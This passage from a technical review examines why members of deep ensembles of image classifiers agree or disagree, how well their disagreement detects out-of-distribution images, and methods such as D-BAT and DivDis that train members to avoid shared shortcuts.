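They ran the test images through each network, recorded the activations just before the final layer, and reduced them to 50 principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which the activations vary most. Each direction counts as one feature of that network. The researchers then matched features across networks. If two features had strongly correlated values over the test images, they counted as the same feature. This sorted the 1,000 directions into 680 distinct features. Finally, the researchers marked a feature as present in an image if its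 value there was high enough. The results form a three-way table called the interaction tensor:

$$\Omega_{mnt} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if network } m \text{ has feature } t \text{ and image } n \text{ contains it,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The 1,000 directions group into 680 features, so at least 360 of the features each appear in only one network. That number depends on the threshold for a match, which Jiang, Baek and Kolter set at the top 10% of correlations. A looser threshold would make the networks look more alike.

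A few features occur in many images, and many others are rare. The more images contain a feature, the more networks have learned it. Pairs of networks that shared many features consistently made many of the same mistakes, while pairs that shared fewer varied widely in how many mistakes they had in common.

The ensemble was most confident about images with few features, which looked much alike within each class. Images with many features had more rare ones and included unusual examples and odd viewpoints. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, by contrast, images with all of a class's features are the easy ones. Jiang, Baek and Kolter suggest that networks disagree about unusual images because each has learned a different selection of rare features. But the high feature count could also result from low confidence, since an image that a network cannot clearly classify may activate directions associated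 with several classes at once.

Their simplified model of this process has two classes and two types of image, common and rare. If each image contains $n$ of the $t$ features available for its type and class, and a network has learned $c$ of those $t$, the network recognises the image when at least one feature overlaps and guesses otherwise. Its accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\binom{t-c}{n}\bigg/\binom{t}{n}.$$

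With the model's default settings, a network has learned 7 of 20 common features and 3 of 180 rare ones. Each common image contains 5 common features, and accuracy on these images is 95.8%. Each rare image contains 10 rare features, but accuracy is only 57.9% because the network has learned so few of them. If 70% of images are common, overall accuracy is 84.5%. The model also assumes that networks with any feature in common make the same guess 90% of the time, which gives an agreement rate of 88.3%. This is fairly close to the overall accuracy, even though the model assumes nothing about calibration.

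The model predicts that merging classes should leave the gap between agreement and accuracy unchanged, while changing the mix of common and rare features should alter it. On CIFAR-10, the gap stayed at 4 or 5 percentage points when the researchers merged the ten classes into five, three or two. When they divided the images into five groups by the amount of blue and trained separate networks on each group, the gap ranged from 5 to 10 points. They link a large gap to the visual variety of the images with the least blue, but the gap was 8 points in that group and 10 in the middle group, so this part of the explanation is weaker.

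### Atypical images and minority groups

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested single networks and found that they were less accurate and more overconfident on atypical images. To score atypicality, they fitted a normal distribution to the activations of each class's training images just before the final layer. Even among images classified with similar confidence, the networks were more overconfident on the atypical ones. They also proved a similar result for logistic regression with normally distributed inputs, where overconfidence grows with the input's distance from the centre of the data.

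The score uses the classifier's own activations, so it could miss the images most relevant to shortcut learning. If those activations mainly represent the background, a landbird on water will look like a typical waterbird. The experiments also don't show whether several networks would disagree about an atypical image or make the same overconfident mistake.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* compared ten networks on each of two medical tasks. The networks for each task started from the same ImageNet pretraining and differed only in the random weights added for fine-tuning. The first task was to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Performance varied more between the networks on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller number of test images (287 against 3,712) did not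 easily explain the difference. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

In the second experiment, networks classified skin conditions, and the researchers compared their accuracy across skin types. Accuracy varied more between networks for two of the skin types than for the whole test set. Chance could explain the larger variation in one group (437 images, p = 0.29) but was a less likely explanation in the other (798 images, p = 0.03), though the researchers call the analysis exploratory. An engineer who trained only one network might conclude that the training procedure treats skin types fairly or unfairly, when the result depends partly on the random seed.

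### Different training recipes

Changing the training recipe makes networks differ more than changing the seed. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 networks, most of them between 74% and 78% accurate on ImageNet. They paired a standard ResNet-50 with each of the others and measured the share of images that only one of the two classified correctly. This share was smallest when only the seed differed. It was larger when training settings such as the learning rate differed, followed by the architecture and the training objective, and largest when the training data differed.

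ALIGN, which learned from a separate collection of images paired with text, was the most different partner. ResNet-50 was 76.5% accurate and ALIGN 75.5%, but together they reached 83.4%. The two differed in both training data and objective, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered more. Adding ALIGN to other networks gave uneven gains, raising one from 80.9% to 84.9% but another only from 82.9% to 83.2%.

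Networks with different training data also specialised. A version of CLIP was more confident and more often right about man-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on animals and other natural subjects. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect this difference comes from how each dataset was collected. Networks that differed only in architecture specialised too, but not in particular groups of classes.

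Most of these studies date from 2020 to 2023. More recent work with pretrained networks also finds that the seed has a smaller effect than the pretraining. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compares the visual concepts learned by networks fine-tuned on photographs of birds. Two networks with the same pretraining but different seeds had an average similarity of about 0.89, against about 0.80 for networks with different pretraining. Changing the seed still changed some of the concepts. The paper compares only two seeds.

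*Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) reports results for four pretrained networks fine-tuned on chest X-rays. Each network's score is the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above one without it. Across three new seeds, the standard deviation of the score was at most 0.001 for two of the networks, 0.006 for the third and 0.014 for the fourth. The fourth averaged 0.579 with the new seeds, compared with 0.616 with the original seed. Even where scores were stable, the networks may have disagreed on individual patients by making different mistakes equally often.

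### Finding the feature behind a disagreement

Two networks can disagree because they learned different features, because they weight the same features differently, or because both are nearly undecided. Their predictions alone are not enough to identify the cause. The interaction tensor narrows down the cause by comparing internal features, but these features are unlabeled statistical directions. A direction could represent a bird, its background or a mixture of both, and the network might barely use it.

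Identifying the feature requires changing it while keeping the rest of the input fixed, which is easier with text. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* also reports an experiment with the language model BERT, which the researchers pretrained five times with different seeds. They fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They then used each network to compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. Because only the subject of the sentence changed, the difference between the two ratings shows how strongly a network associates the profession with one gender. Across the networks, the correlation between these differences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while ordinary test scores ranged only from 0.87 to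 0.90. The researchers had no comparable test for the retinal photographs, where a new camera can change many properties of an image at once.

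## Benchmarks: whether disagreement reveals out-of-distribution images

On large photograph benchmarks, disagreement among ensemble members has been a weaker signal that an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) than the members' low confidence. Many researchers use mutual information, which measures this disagreement, to detect OOD images. They expect members to disagree more on OOD images because training pushes members to agree on the training images but constrains them less on images unlike those. One possible reason disagreement is the weaker signal is that networks often make similar, low-confidence predictions on very unusual images.

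### How researchers score OOD detection

A detector gives each image an uncertainty score $U(x)$ and flags the image as OOD if the score reaches a threshold. Researchers test it on a mixture of ordinary test images and images from another dataset, which usually contains none of the training classes. The most common summary is the AUROC, the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ordinary one. Kobayashi and colleagues also used the AUROC.

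The false positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR@95, more closely reflects how an engineer would use a detector. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the OOD images, then measure the share of ordinary images it flags by mistake. Some papers swap the roles of the two kinds of image, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

A score can do well on AUROC but badly on FPR@95. If a tenth of the OOD images score below every ordinary image and the rest score above them all, the AUROC is 0.9, but the FPR@95 is 100%. Mutual information could produce this result if the ensemble members confidently agreed about a minority of the OOD images, for instance because they shared a shortcut.

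Several scores need only one network. Examples are its highest class probability, the entropy of its prediction, and its energy,

$$U(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{v_k},$$

where $v_k$ is the output for class $k$ before the network converts its outputs to probabilities. Energy is high when the outputs for all classes are low. With an ensemble, researchers can average any of these scores over the members.

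### Mutual information on ImageNet

*On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) tests an ensemble of five ResNet-50s, trained with different seeds on 200 ImageNet classes. The nine OOD test collections range from photographs of similar classes to textures, medical images and random noise. The table also shows separate results for iNaturalist, the collection of nature photographs.

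| Score | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR@95 | FPR@95 on iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, single network | 0.860 | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| Energy, single network | 0.886 | 47.7% | 46.2% |
| Mutual information | 0.835 | 78.8% | 90.1% |
| Average entropy of members | 0.881 | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.882 | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Average energy of members | 0.902 | 43.4% | 40.1% |

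Mutual information was worse at detecting OOD images than the entropy of a single network, by 17 percentage points on average and 31 on iNaturalist. Adding mutual information to the members' average entropy gives the entropy of the average prediction, which detected OOD images no better than the average entropy alone.

An unusual photograph often makes each member spread its probability over many classes, which limits the confident disagreement that mutual information measures. Xia and Bouganis also compared images with the same average entropy and found similar mutual information for ordinary and OOD images. It was slightly higher on textures, where including it did help detection.

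Mutual information performed best on ImageNet-O, a collection of OOD images chosen because a trained ResNet was confident about them. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the ensemble members were individually confident on these images too, and so could disagree strongly. Shortcuts can also make networks confident on OOD images, but members that share a shortcut would not disagree.

Averaging the ensemble members' scores still improved detection. Xia and Bouganis explain this by treating each member as a separate detector. One member may give an OOD image a low score when the others do not, so averaging removes some of the mistakes. In this account, the members must differ, but how much they disagree about an image need not indicate whether it is OOD.

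### What disagreement adds to confidence

The ImageNet test used new classes. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, studied familiar classes in images from other sources or with artificial corruption. They trained ensembles of five, using ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. To measure the uncertainty of a prediction $p$, they used $U(p) = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, which gives an exact split for an ensemble of $M$ members:

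$$U(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U(p_m) + \sum_c \mathrm{Var}_m(p_{m,c}).$$

The first term is the members' average uncertainty, and the second is the variance of their predictions, a measure of disagreement.

As expected, the variance was higher on the OOD images. But when Abe and colleagues compared images on which the members were equally unsure on average, the variance was nearly the same for OOD and in-distribution images. The remaining differences were a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Disagreement rose with the members' uncertainty and gave almost no further information about whether an image was OOD.

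Abe and colleagues found that one wider network gave most of the benefit of an ensemble of four ResNet-18s. They compared the two using the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. Both scored about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for much the same images. Across images, their gains had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR10.1.

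The relationship between ordinary and OOD accuracy was also the same for ensembles as for single networks. Ensembles were more accurate than their members on OOD images, but only by as much as their higher accuracy on ordinary images would predict. The same held for ensembles that mixed architectures. Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, because training one large network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward.

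### Forcing members to disagree

If ordinary members are too similar, training them to differ might help. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this with 574 ensembles, which had three members on ImageNet and four on three smaller datasets. One of their four methods minimises

$$(1-w)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ell(p_m, y) + w\,\ell(\bar p, y),$$

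where $\ell$ is the loss and $y$ the correct label. Ordinary training corresponds to $w = 0$. At $w = 0.9$, the loss depends mainly on the average prediction, so members can differ at little cost as long as their average is good. A negative $w$ discourages disagreement.

Across all four methods, the effect on accuracy depended on the size of the networks:

| Networks | Encouraging disagreement | Discouraging disagreement |
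|---|---|---|
| Small | Improved 73% of 86 ensembles | Worsened 56% of 82 ensembles |
| Large | Worsened 61% of 134 ensembles | Left 74% of 149 ensembles no worse |

On ImageNet, the accuracy of three ResNet-18s fell from 71.5% with ordinary training to 71.1% at $w = 0.5$ and 70.2% at $w = 0.9$. Results on CIFAR10.1 followed the same pattern as those on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

Training ensemble members to disagree can make large networks less accurate because they are already confident and correct on most images. If every member gives the right class nearly all its probability, at least one has to become less accurate for them to disagree. Abe and colleagues found that ordinary ensembles had correctly classified most of the test images that showed the most disagreement after this training. Small networks make more mistakes and are less confident, so greater variety can help them.

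Networks with different architectures can differ without this drawback, but choosing stronger networks helped more. Among over 1,000 ensembles built from a pool of trained networks, the best combined the most accurate networks, even though those networks made very similar predictions.

These experiments measured prediction quality rather than OOD detection. They also encouraged disagreement on the training images, so they don't rule out methods that encourage it only on other images.

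### Predictions that approach a constant

Researchers have often described networks as erratic and overconfident on OOD inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often approach a constant as images move further from the training data. It is close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the image:

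$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f, y_i).$$

For cross-entropy, this constant assigns each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels, which is 10% each if there are ten equally common classes. For squared error, it is the average training label.

On OOD images, the network's output comes to be dominated by its bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its signal. A typical layer computes $\sigma(W\phi(x) + b)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the features from the layer below, $W$ is the weights, $b$ is the bias terms, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. After training, $W$ responds mainly to the few directions in which the training images' features lie. An OOD image's features overlap less with these directions, so $W\phi(x)$ is smaller. The signal shrinks further at each layer, while the bias terms stay the same. If each of five layers passed on 70% of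 the usual signal, only 17% would remain at the end.

Kang and colleagues observed these steps in networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the signal in the later layers shrank, and less of it lay along the weights' main directions. They also calculated what a network would predict if the signal in a late layer were zero, and the result was close to the best constant prediction. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed the same trends on sketches and artistic renditions.

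A proof for deep, wide ReLU networks supports the mechanism. Each trained layer in these networks responds almost entirely to one direction, so an input whose features miss that direction in any layer produces a small output. The final bias approximates the best constant prediction if the training examples with the smallest margins have the same mix of labels as the full dataset.

The wider evidence comes from eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews, with five training runs for each. The shifts included blur, sketches and skin photographs from another country. To measure each shift, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the test data from the training data. The more easily the classifier told them apart, the closer the networks' predictions were to the constant. Some networks predicted a range as well as an average, and their ranges widened on shifted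 images, so the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero.

The test on product reviews may exaggerate the effect. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only the reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could bring the predictions closer to the constant.

This tendency can lead a single network to abstain on unusual images. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer, with +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. As the images became more unusual, the networks predicted rewards closer to these values and abstained more often.

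### When members approach the same constant

All members of a deep ensemble train on the same labels, so their predictions should approach the same constant on very unusual images. Their disagreement could then shrink while the entropy of each prediction stayed high. Kang and colleagues did not measure disagreement, so this is an inference, but it would help explain why entropy detected OOD images better than mutual information did on ImageNet. Young's collapse theorem describes a similar outcome, in which members agree on an uncertain prediction.

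Suppose two members are certain of different classes in a balanced ten-class task, and both predictions then move towards 10% for every class:

| Distance moved towards the constant | Entropy of the average prediction | Mutual information | Labels differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Half | 1.92 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Nine tenths | 2.28 | 0.02 | Yes |

The two members still choose different labels nine tenths of the way along, but mutual information has fallen almost to zero. Entropy has more than tripled and would be a much clearer warning.

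Not every OOD image has this effect. Kang and colleagues found that digits altered to fool a network produced larger internal signals than ordinary digits, and predictions further from the constant. They also found that networks trained to estimate age from faces predicted higher ages as speckled noise was added. They suggest that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. The ensembles that Wimmer and colleagues trained with colour shortcuts also made confident, conflicting predictions about an unseen digit.

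Like conflict images, the noisy faces contain a cue the network has learned to use. An image of a landbird on water has a clear water background, so the signal from the shortcut need not weaken. If it doesn't, and all members rely on the background, entropy would be no better than mutual information at detecting the image.

A network can also become more confident on inputs very far from the training data. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews results showing that a ReLU network is linear in each outermost region of its input space. Its outputs can therefore keep growing as an input moves outwards, and its confidence can become arbitrarily high. In the paper's own synthetic task, deep ensembles were confidently wrong about distant inputs. Images have a limited range of pixel values, and the proof by Kang and colleagues assumes inputs of limited size, so the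 two findings need not conflict.

### Members that share a frozen encoder

One way to build an ensemble with little compute is to freeze a pretrained network's encoder, the part that extracts features, and train several small classifiers, or heads, on top. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026) trained 32 linear heads, which differed only in their initial weights, on a ResNet-18 that was 94% accurate on CIFAR-10. The "near" OOD images came from two collections of everyday objects, and the "far" ones were digits, house numbers and textures.

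| Score | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | FPR@95, near | FPR@95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability, one network | 0.859 | 0.909 | 53.1% | 28.2% |
| Distance to similar training images | 0.887 | 0.934 | 43.0% | 21.8% |
| Mutual information, ordinary heads | 0.812 | 0.858 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Mutual information, different weights encouraged | 0.843 | 0.892 | 76.9% | 34.3% |
| Mutual information, different activations encouraged | 0.858 | 0.912 | 66.3% | 28.8% |

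The ordinary heads had converged towards the same function, and their disagreement detected out-of-distribution images less well than the original network's confidence did. Gillis and colleagues attribute the convergence to gradients that the heads share through the encoder, but the encoder was frozen in this test. A simpler explanation is that a linear classifier on fixed features has no separate good solutions for the heads to find.

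Encouraging differences between the heads' weights helped somewhat. Giving each head a small internal layer and penalising correlations between those layers' activations worked best. Even then, mutual information detected out-of-distribution images only about as well as a single network's confidence, and a much stronger penalty made detection worse.

More disagreement did not guarantee better detection. In another experiment, Gillis and colleagues trained small networks on five CIFAR-10 classes and used the other five classes and house numbers as OOD images. They compared ten heads on a shared encoder with ten separately trained networks:

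| Members | Variance of predictions on ordinary images | AUROC, other classes | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network (its confidence) | – | 0.623 | 0.723 |
| Heads, different weights encouraged | 0.00005 | 0.644 | 0.679 |
| Heads, different activations encouraged | 0.0093 | 0.591 | 0.605 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.0221 | 0.666 | 0.672 |

Encouraging different activations raised the variance more than a hundredfold and made detection worse. Gillis and colleagues attribute this to the encoder's weak features. The full deep ensemble detected the unfamiliar classes best, but a single network's confidence was better at detecting images of house numbers.

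Heads that share a network sometimes detect OOD images about as well as separate networks do. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, a 2026 paper on satellite images, used an objective meant to make heads disagree on inputs unlike the training data. The objective raised the AUROC of mutual information by 2.1 to 2.7 percentage points on four OOD collections. With one of the two architectures, the heads detected OOD images better than five separate networks did.

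### A change that no member can detect

Members can also agree because they all ignore the information that has changed. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested three networks that predict what a simulated robot will see after it pushes a block. All three used features from the same frozen image encoder, DINOv2. The researchers changed the conditions partway through 200 trials and compared each with an identical trial without the change:

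| Change | Error in the block's predicted position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 times as large | 0.77 times as large |
| New lighting, same physics | – | 1.13 times as large |

With a threshold that gave false alarms in 5% of normal trials, disagreement flagged only 2% of trials with a slippery floor. Yet the encoder's features did contain evidence of the change, because a small classifier given the same three frames as the predictors distinguished slippery floors from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.77.

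The predictors did not use that evidence. Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all signs of the block's motion, and the prediction error changed by less than 3%. They argue that more varied initial weights would not help, because members cannot disagree about something none of them represents. An ensemble may fail in the same way if every member relies on the same shortcut and ignores the core feature.

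Disagreement was still useful under familiar conditions, where its rank correlation with the error one step ahead was 0.56. The experiment covers one task, and the three networks trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model, though that model also ignored the block's motion.

### Large networks that behave like ensembles

Separately trained networks can also end up making similar predictions. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) found that ensemble members disagree less as networks get larger, in both ResNets and vision transformers. He suggests that a large network acts as an ensemble of smaller ones. If each member were the average of $n$ independent smaller predictors, the variance between members would be $1/n$ of the variance between those predictors. Kirsch recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting large networks into varied parts.

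Ensemble members converge more in some fields than in others. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, ensembles of five gave the correct labels less than 1% more probability than single networks did, compared with roughly 20% more in earlier image benchmarks. Using ten members made almost no difference. The paper links the members' similarity to the way graph networks repeatedly average information from neighbouring nodes, which image classifiers do not do in the same way.

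### Where ensembles still help

In recent tests on pretrained image networks, ensembles still outperform single networks. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. Each ensemble had four members, and the detection score was the highest class probability in the members' average prediction.

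| Method | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.766 | 80.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.792 | 78.0% |
| Singular value ensemble | 0.816 | 66.8% |
| LoRA ensemble | 0.828 | 64.3% |

The last two methods keep most of the pretrained weights fixed. A LoRA ensemble gives each member a small set of additional trained weights in many layers. A singular value ensemble splits each weight matrix into fixed directions and trains a separate set of strengths for these directions for each member. Both detected out-of-distribution images better than four fully fine-tuned networks, so sharing pretrained weights need not harm detection if members can differ throughout the network. Part of the gain may come from better classification, since the LoRA ensemble was also the most accurate on CIFAR-100.

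Disagreement, measured by average mutual information, was 3.2 times as high on OOD images as on ordinary images for the deep ensemble and 3.4 times as high for the singular value ensemble. These averages don't show how well mutual information would distinguish individual OOD images from ordinary ones, and the detection results in the table don't use it.

Ensembles can also make confidence more trustworthy on ordinary images. In the experiment by Gillis and colleagues with five CIFAR-10 classes, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11.9 percentage points for one network and 3.5 for an ensemble of ten separate networks.

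Turkoglu and colleagues warn that members built from one pretrained network can inherit its spurious correlations. *COOkeD* (2025) instead detects OOD inputs by combining an ordinary classifier with versions of CLIP, which differ from it in architecture, training objective and pretraining data. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that networks trained on different data share fewer mistakes, so such a mixture is less likely to depend on a single shortcut, unless both training sets contain it.

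## Interventions: training members to disagree

When every member of an ensemble relies on the same shortcut, either the training data contain no other usable feature or they contain one that the members did not learn. Researchers can test which is true by training members to fit the same labels but give different answers on other images. If a second member does this and still classifies new images well, the data must support a second rule. That rule may use the core feature, in which case one member avoids the shortcut. Abe and colleagues trained members to disagree on the training images themselves, where large networks are already mostly right. The best-known methods train them to disagree on unlabelled OOD images instead.

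### D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced D-BAT, short for "diversity by disagreement training". They train one network in the ordinary way and then a second one that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{(x,y)} \ell(h_2(x), y) + \alpha \sum_{\tilde x} A(\tilde x)\Big), \qquad A(\tilde x) = -\log\big(p_1^{(0)} p_2^{(1)} + p_1^{(1)} p_2^{(0)}\big).$$

The first sum is the usual loss on the $N$ labelled training images. The second is a penalty on the unlabelled images $\tilde x$, where $p_i^{(y)}$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to class $y$, and $\alpha$ weights the penalty. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that two labels, one drawn at random from each network's prediction, would differ. If the first network gives "waterbird" a probability of 90%, the penalty is 1.71 when the second network also gives it 90%, 0.69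 when the second gives each class 50%, and 0.20 when the second gives "landbird" 90%.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this produces a member with a different feature in a simple case. Colour and shape both determine the label in training, and the first member uses only colour:

| Image | Role | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | Training, label A | A | A |
| Green square | Training, label B | B | B |
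| Red square | Unlabelled | A | B |
| Green circle | Unlabelled | B | A |

The second member has to contradict the first on the last two rows, and shape is the only rule that fits all four rows. With two classes, the opposite of the colour answer on those two rows is the shape answer, so the disagreement term has the same effect as correct labels on the conflict images. The proof therefore depends on unlabelled images that show the features in new combinations.

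Pagliardini and colleagues tested pairs of networks on six datasets. The "dominoes" are the joined images from the last-layer experiments, with a digit as the shortcut and clothing or a vehicle as the core feature. Office-Home contains images of everyday objects in several visual styles, and Camelyon17 contains images of tissue from several hospitals, some of it with tumours. The table gives the accuracy of the better member of each pair, which the researchers chose using labelled validation images.

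| Dataset | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled test images | Ordinary training, second set-up | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST, perfect shortcut | 12.3% | 90.2% | 27.1% | 90.1% |
| Dominoes, clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 89.0% |
| Dominoes, cars and trucks | 50.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | – | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
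| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.3% | 88.8% |

(The second set-up for Colored-MNIST uses only five digits, so random guessing is more accurate there.) The gains were largest where a planted shortcut predicted every training label. In these cases the core feature was available, but models trained the ordinary way did not use it. For cars and trucks, the gain shrank to 8 points when the unlabelled images showed other objects, such as frogs and cats.

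D-BAT can also make an ensemble less confident on unfamiliar images. Pagliardini and colleagues trained four-member ensembles on five CIFAR-10 classes, used images from the other five to train the D-BAT members to disagree, and tested on CIFAR-100. An ordinary deep ensemble often gave one class more than 90% probability, whereas the D-BAT ensemble's highest class probability was below 70% for most images. Accuracy on the five training classes was 91.2% with D-BAT and 92% for the ordinary ensemble.

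### DivDis

Lee, Yao and Finn (2023), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, argue that plain disagreement is the wrong target. A member that always reverses the background member's answer disagrees with it completely but still uses only the background. Their method, DivDis, asks for independence instead. It trains several heads on one shared encoder and, besides the usual loss, minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j)\,\big\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big)$$

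for each pair of heads, where $\hat y_i$ is head $i$'s answer on the unlabelled images. This is also a mutual information, but it measures how well one head's answers predict another's across many images, not how far members disagree about a single image. If the four combinations of bird and background are equally common, a bird head and a background head agree on half the images and the penalty is 0. Two identical heads get the maximum of 0.69, and so do two exactly opposite ones. A further term keeps each head from giving the same label to every unlabelled image.

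After training, someone labels the few images on which the heads differ most, and DivDis keeps the head that gets most of them right. The default is two heads and 16 labels.

Lee and colleagues removed every conflict image from the Waterbirds training set and used the validation images, which have balanced backgrounds, as unlabelled data. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary two-member ensemble. Choosing the better member of the ordinary ensemble with the same labelling step raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, so the two members performed almost equally. DivDis with four labels also did better than last-layer retraining with 128.

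The results on CelebA were much weaker. DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for JTT, a method that retrains a network with extra weight on the images it first got wrong. However, JTT needs shortcut labels to tune its settings, and its accuracy fell to 40.6% without them.

### The right mix of unlabelled images

Pagliardini and colleagues object in turn that DivDis can penalise the correct head. If the unlabelled data consist only of conflict images, a head that correctly classifies the bird always disagrees with the head that relies on the background. Its predictions can then be inferred perfectly from the other head's, and DivDis penalises that dependence.

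In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) show that D-BAT and DivDis suit different unlabelled data. They analyse a two-dimensional task with linear classifiers, where the first member follows the shortcut. D-BAT finds the true rule if the shortcut is wrong on all the unlabelled images, while a version of DivDis that trains its members one after another finds it if the shortcut is wrong on half of them. On such a balanced set, D-BAT pushes the second member past the true rule, because it trains that member to disagree even where the shortcut is correct.

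Images of digits joined to cars and trucks gave the same pattern, and each method's accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the mix differed from its best one. Tuning $\alpha$ or adding members did not recover the lost accuracy. An engineer who doesn't know the shortcut cannot directly measure this mix, which makes it hard to choose between the methods in advance.

### Different gradients on the training images

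An earlier method needs no unlabelled images. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained many small classifiers in parallel and penalised pairs that respond to the same changes in the input. For classifiers $g_1$ and $g_2$ and the features $z$ of a training image, the penalty is

$$\nabla_z g_1^*(z) \cdot \nabla_z g_2^*(z),$$

where $g^*$ is the score of the class that the classifier ranks highest. The gradient shows which features would change that score. If one linear classifier has the weights $(1, 0)$ and another $(0, 1)$, the product is 0. If both have $(1, 0)$, it is 1. The classifiers agree at the training images because they fit the same labels, but different gradients make their predictions diverge as an input moves away from those images.

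Teney and colleagues tested this on collages of four small images, each of which was enough to predict the label in training. At test time, only one of the four still matched the label, and guessing scored 50%. The table shows the best classifier for each test:

| Classifiers trained | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, different seeds only | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
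| 8, with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32, with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96, with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Trained with only that part informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

All 32 classifiers with different seeds used only the digit. The penalty led classifiers to use the other three features, but none reached the accuracy in the last row, which is what the architecture could achieve.

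The effect on photographs was smaller. One dataset shows people doing six activities, such as climbing, in their usual settings during training and in other settings at test time. With 64 classifiers, the penalty raised the best classifier's accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1% and the average from 62.0% to 64.4%. The output penalty from *Gradient Starvation* raised the best classifier's accuracy to 67.0%, so the gain may not depend on the classifiers having different gradients. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, the best classifier improved from 82.9% to 84.2%.

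Two networks can have unrelated gradients and still use the same information. Pagliardini and colleagues suspect that this is why the gradient penalty failed in their dominoes experiment. It also failed in Lee and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, where it scored 33.4%, slightly below an ordinary ensemble. Both experiments used only two classifiers, far fewer than Teney and colleagues recommend.

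### Generated images in place of collected ones

Unlabelled images that break a shortcut may be hard to find, particularly if nobody knows what the shortcut is. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, generate them with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into images like those in its training set. Their method, DiffDiv, trains the diffusion model on the same data as the ensemble, in which all the features match the label perfectly. The model can still produce combinations absent from that data, such as a green heart when no heart in the data was green.

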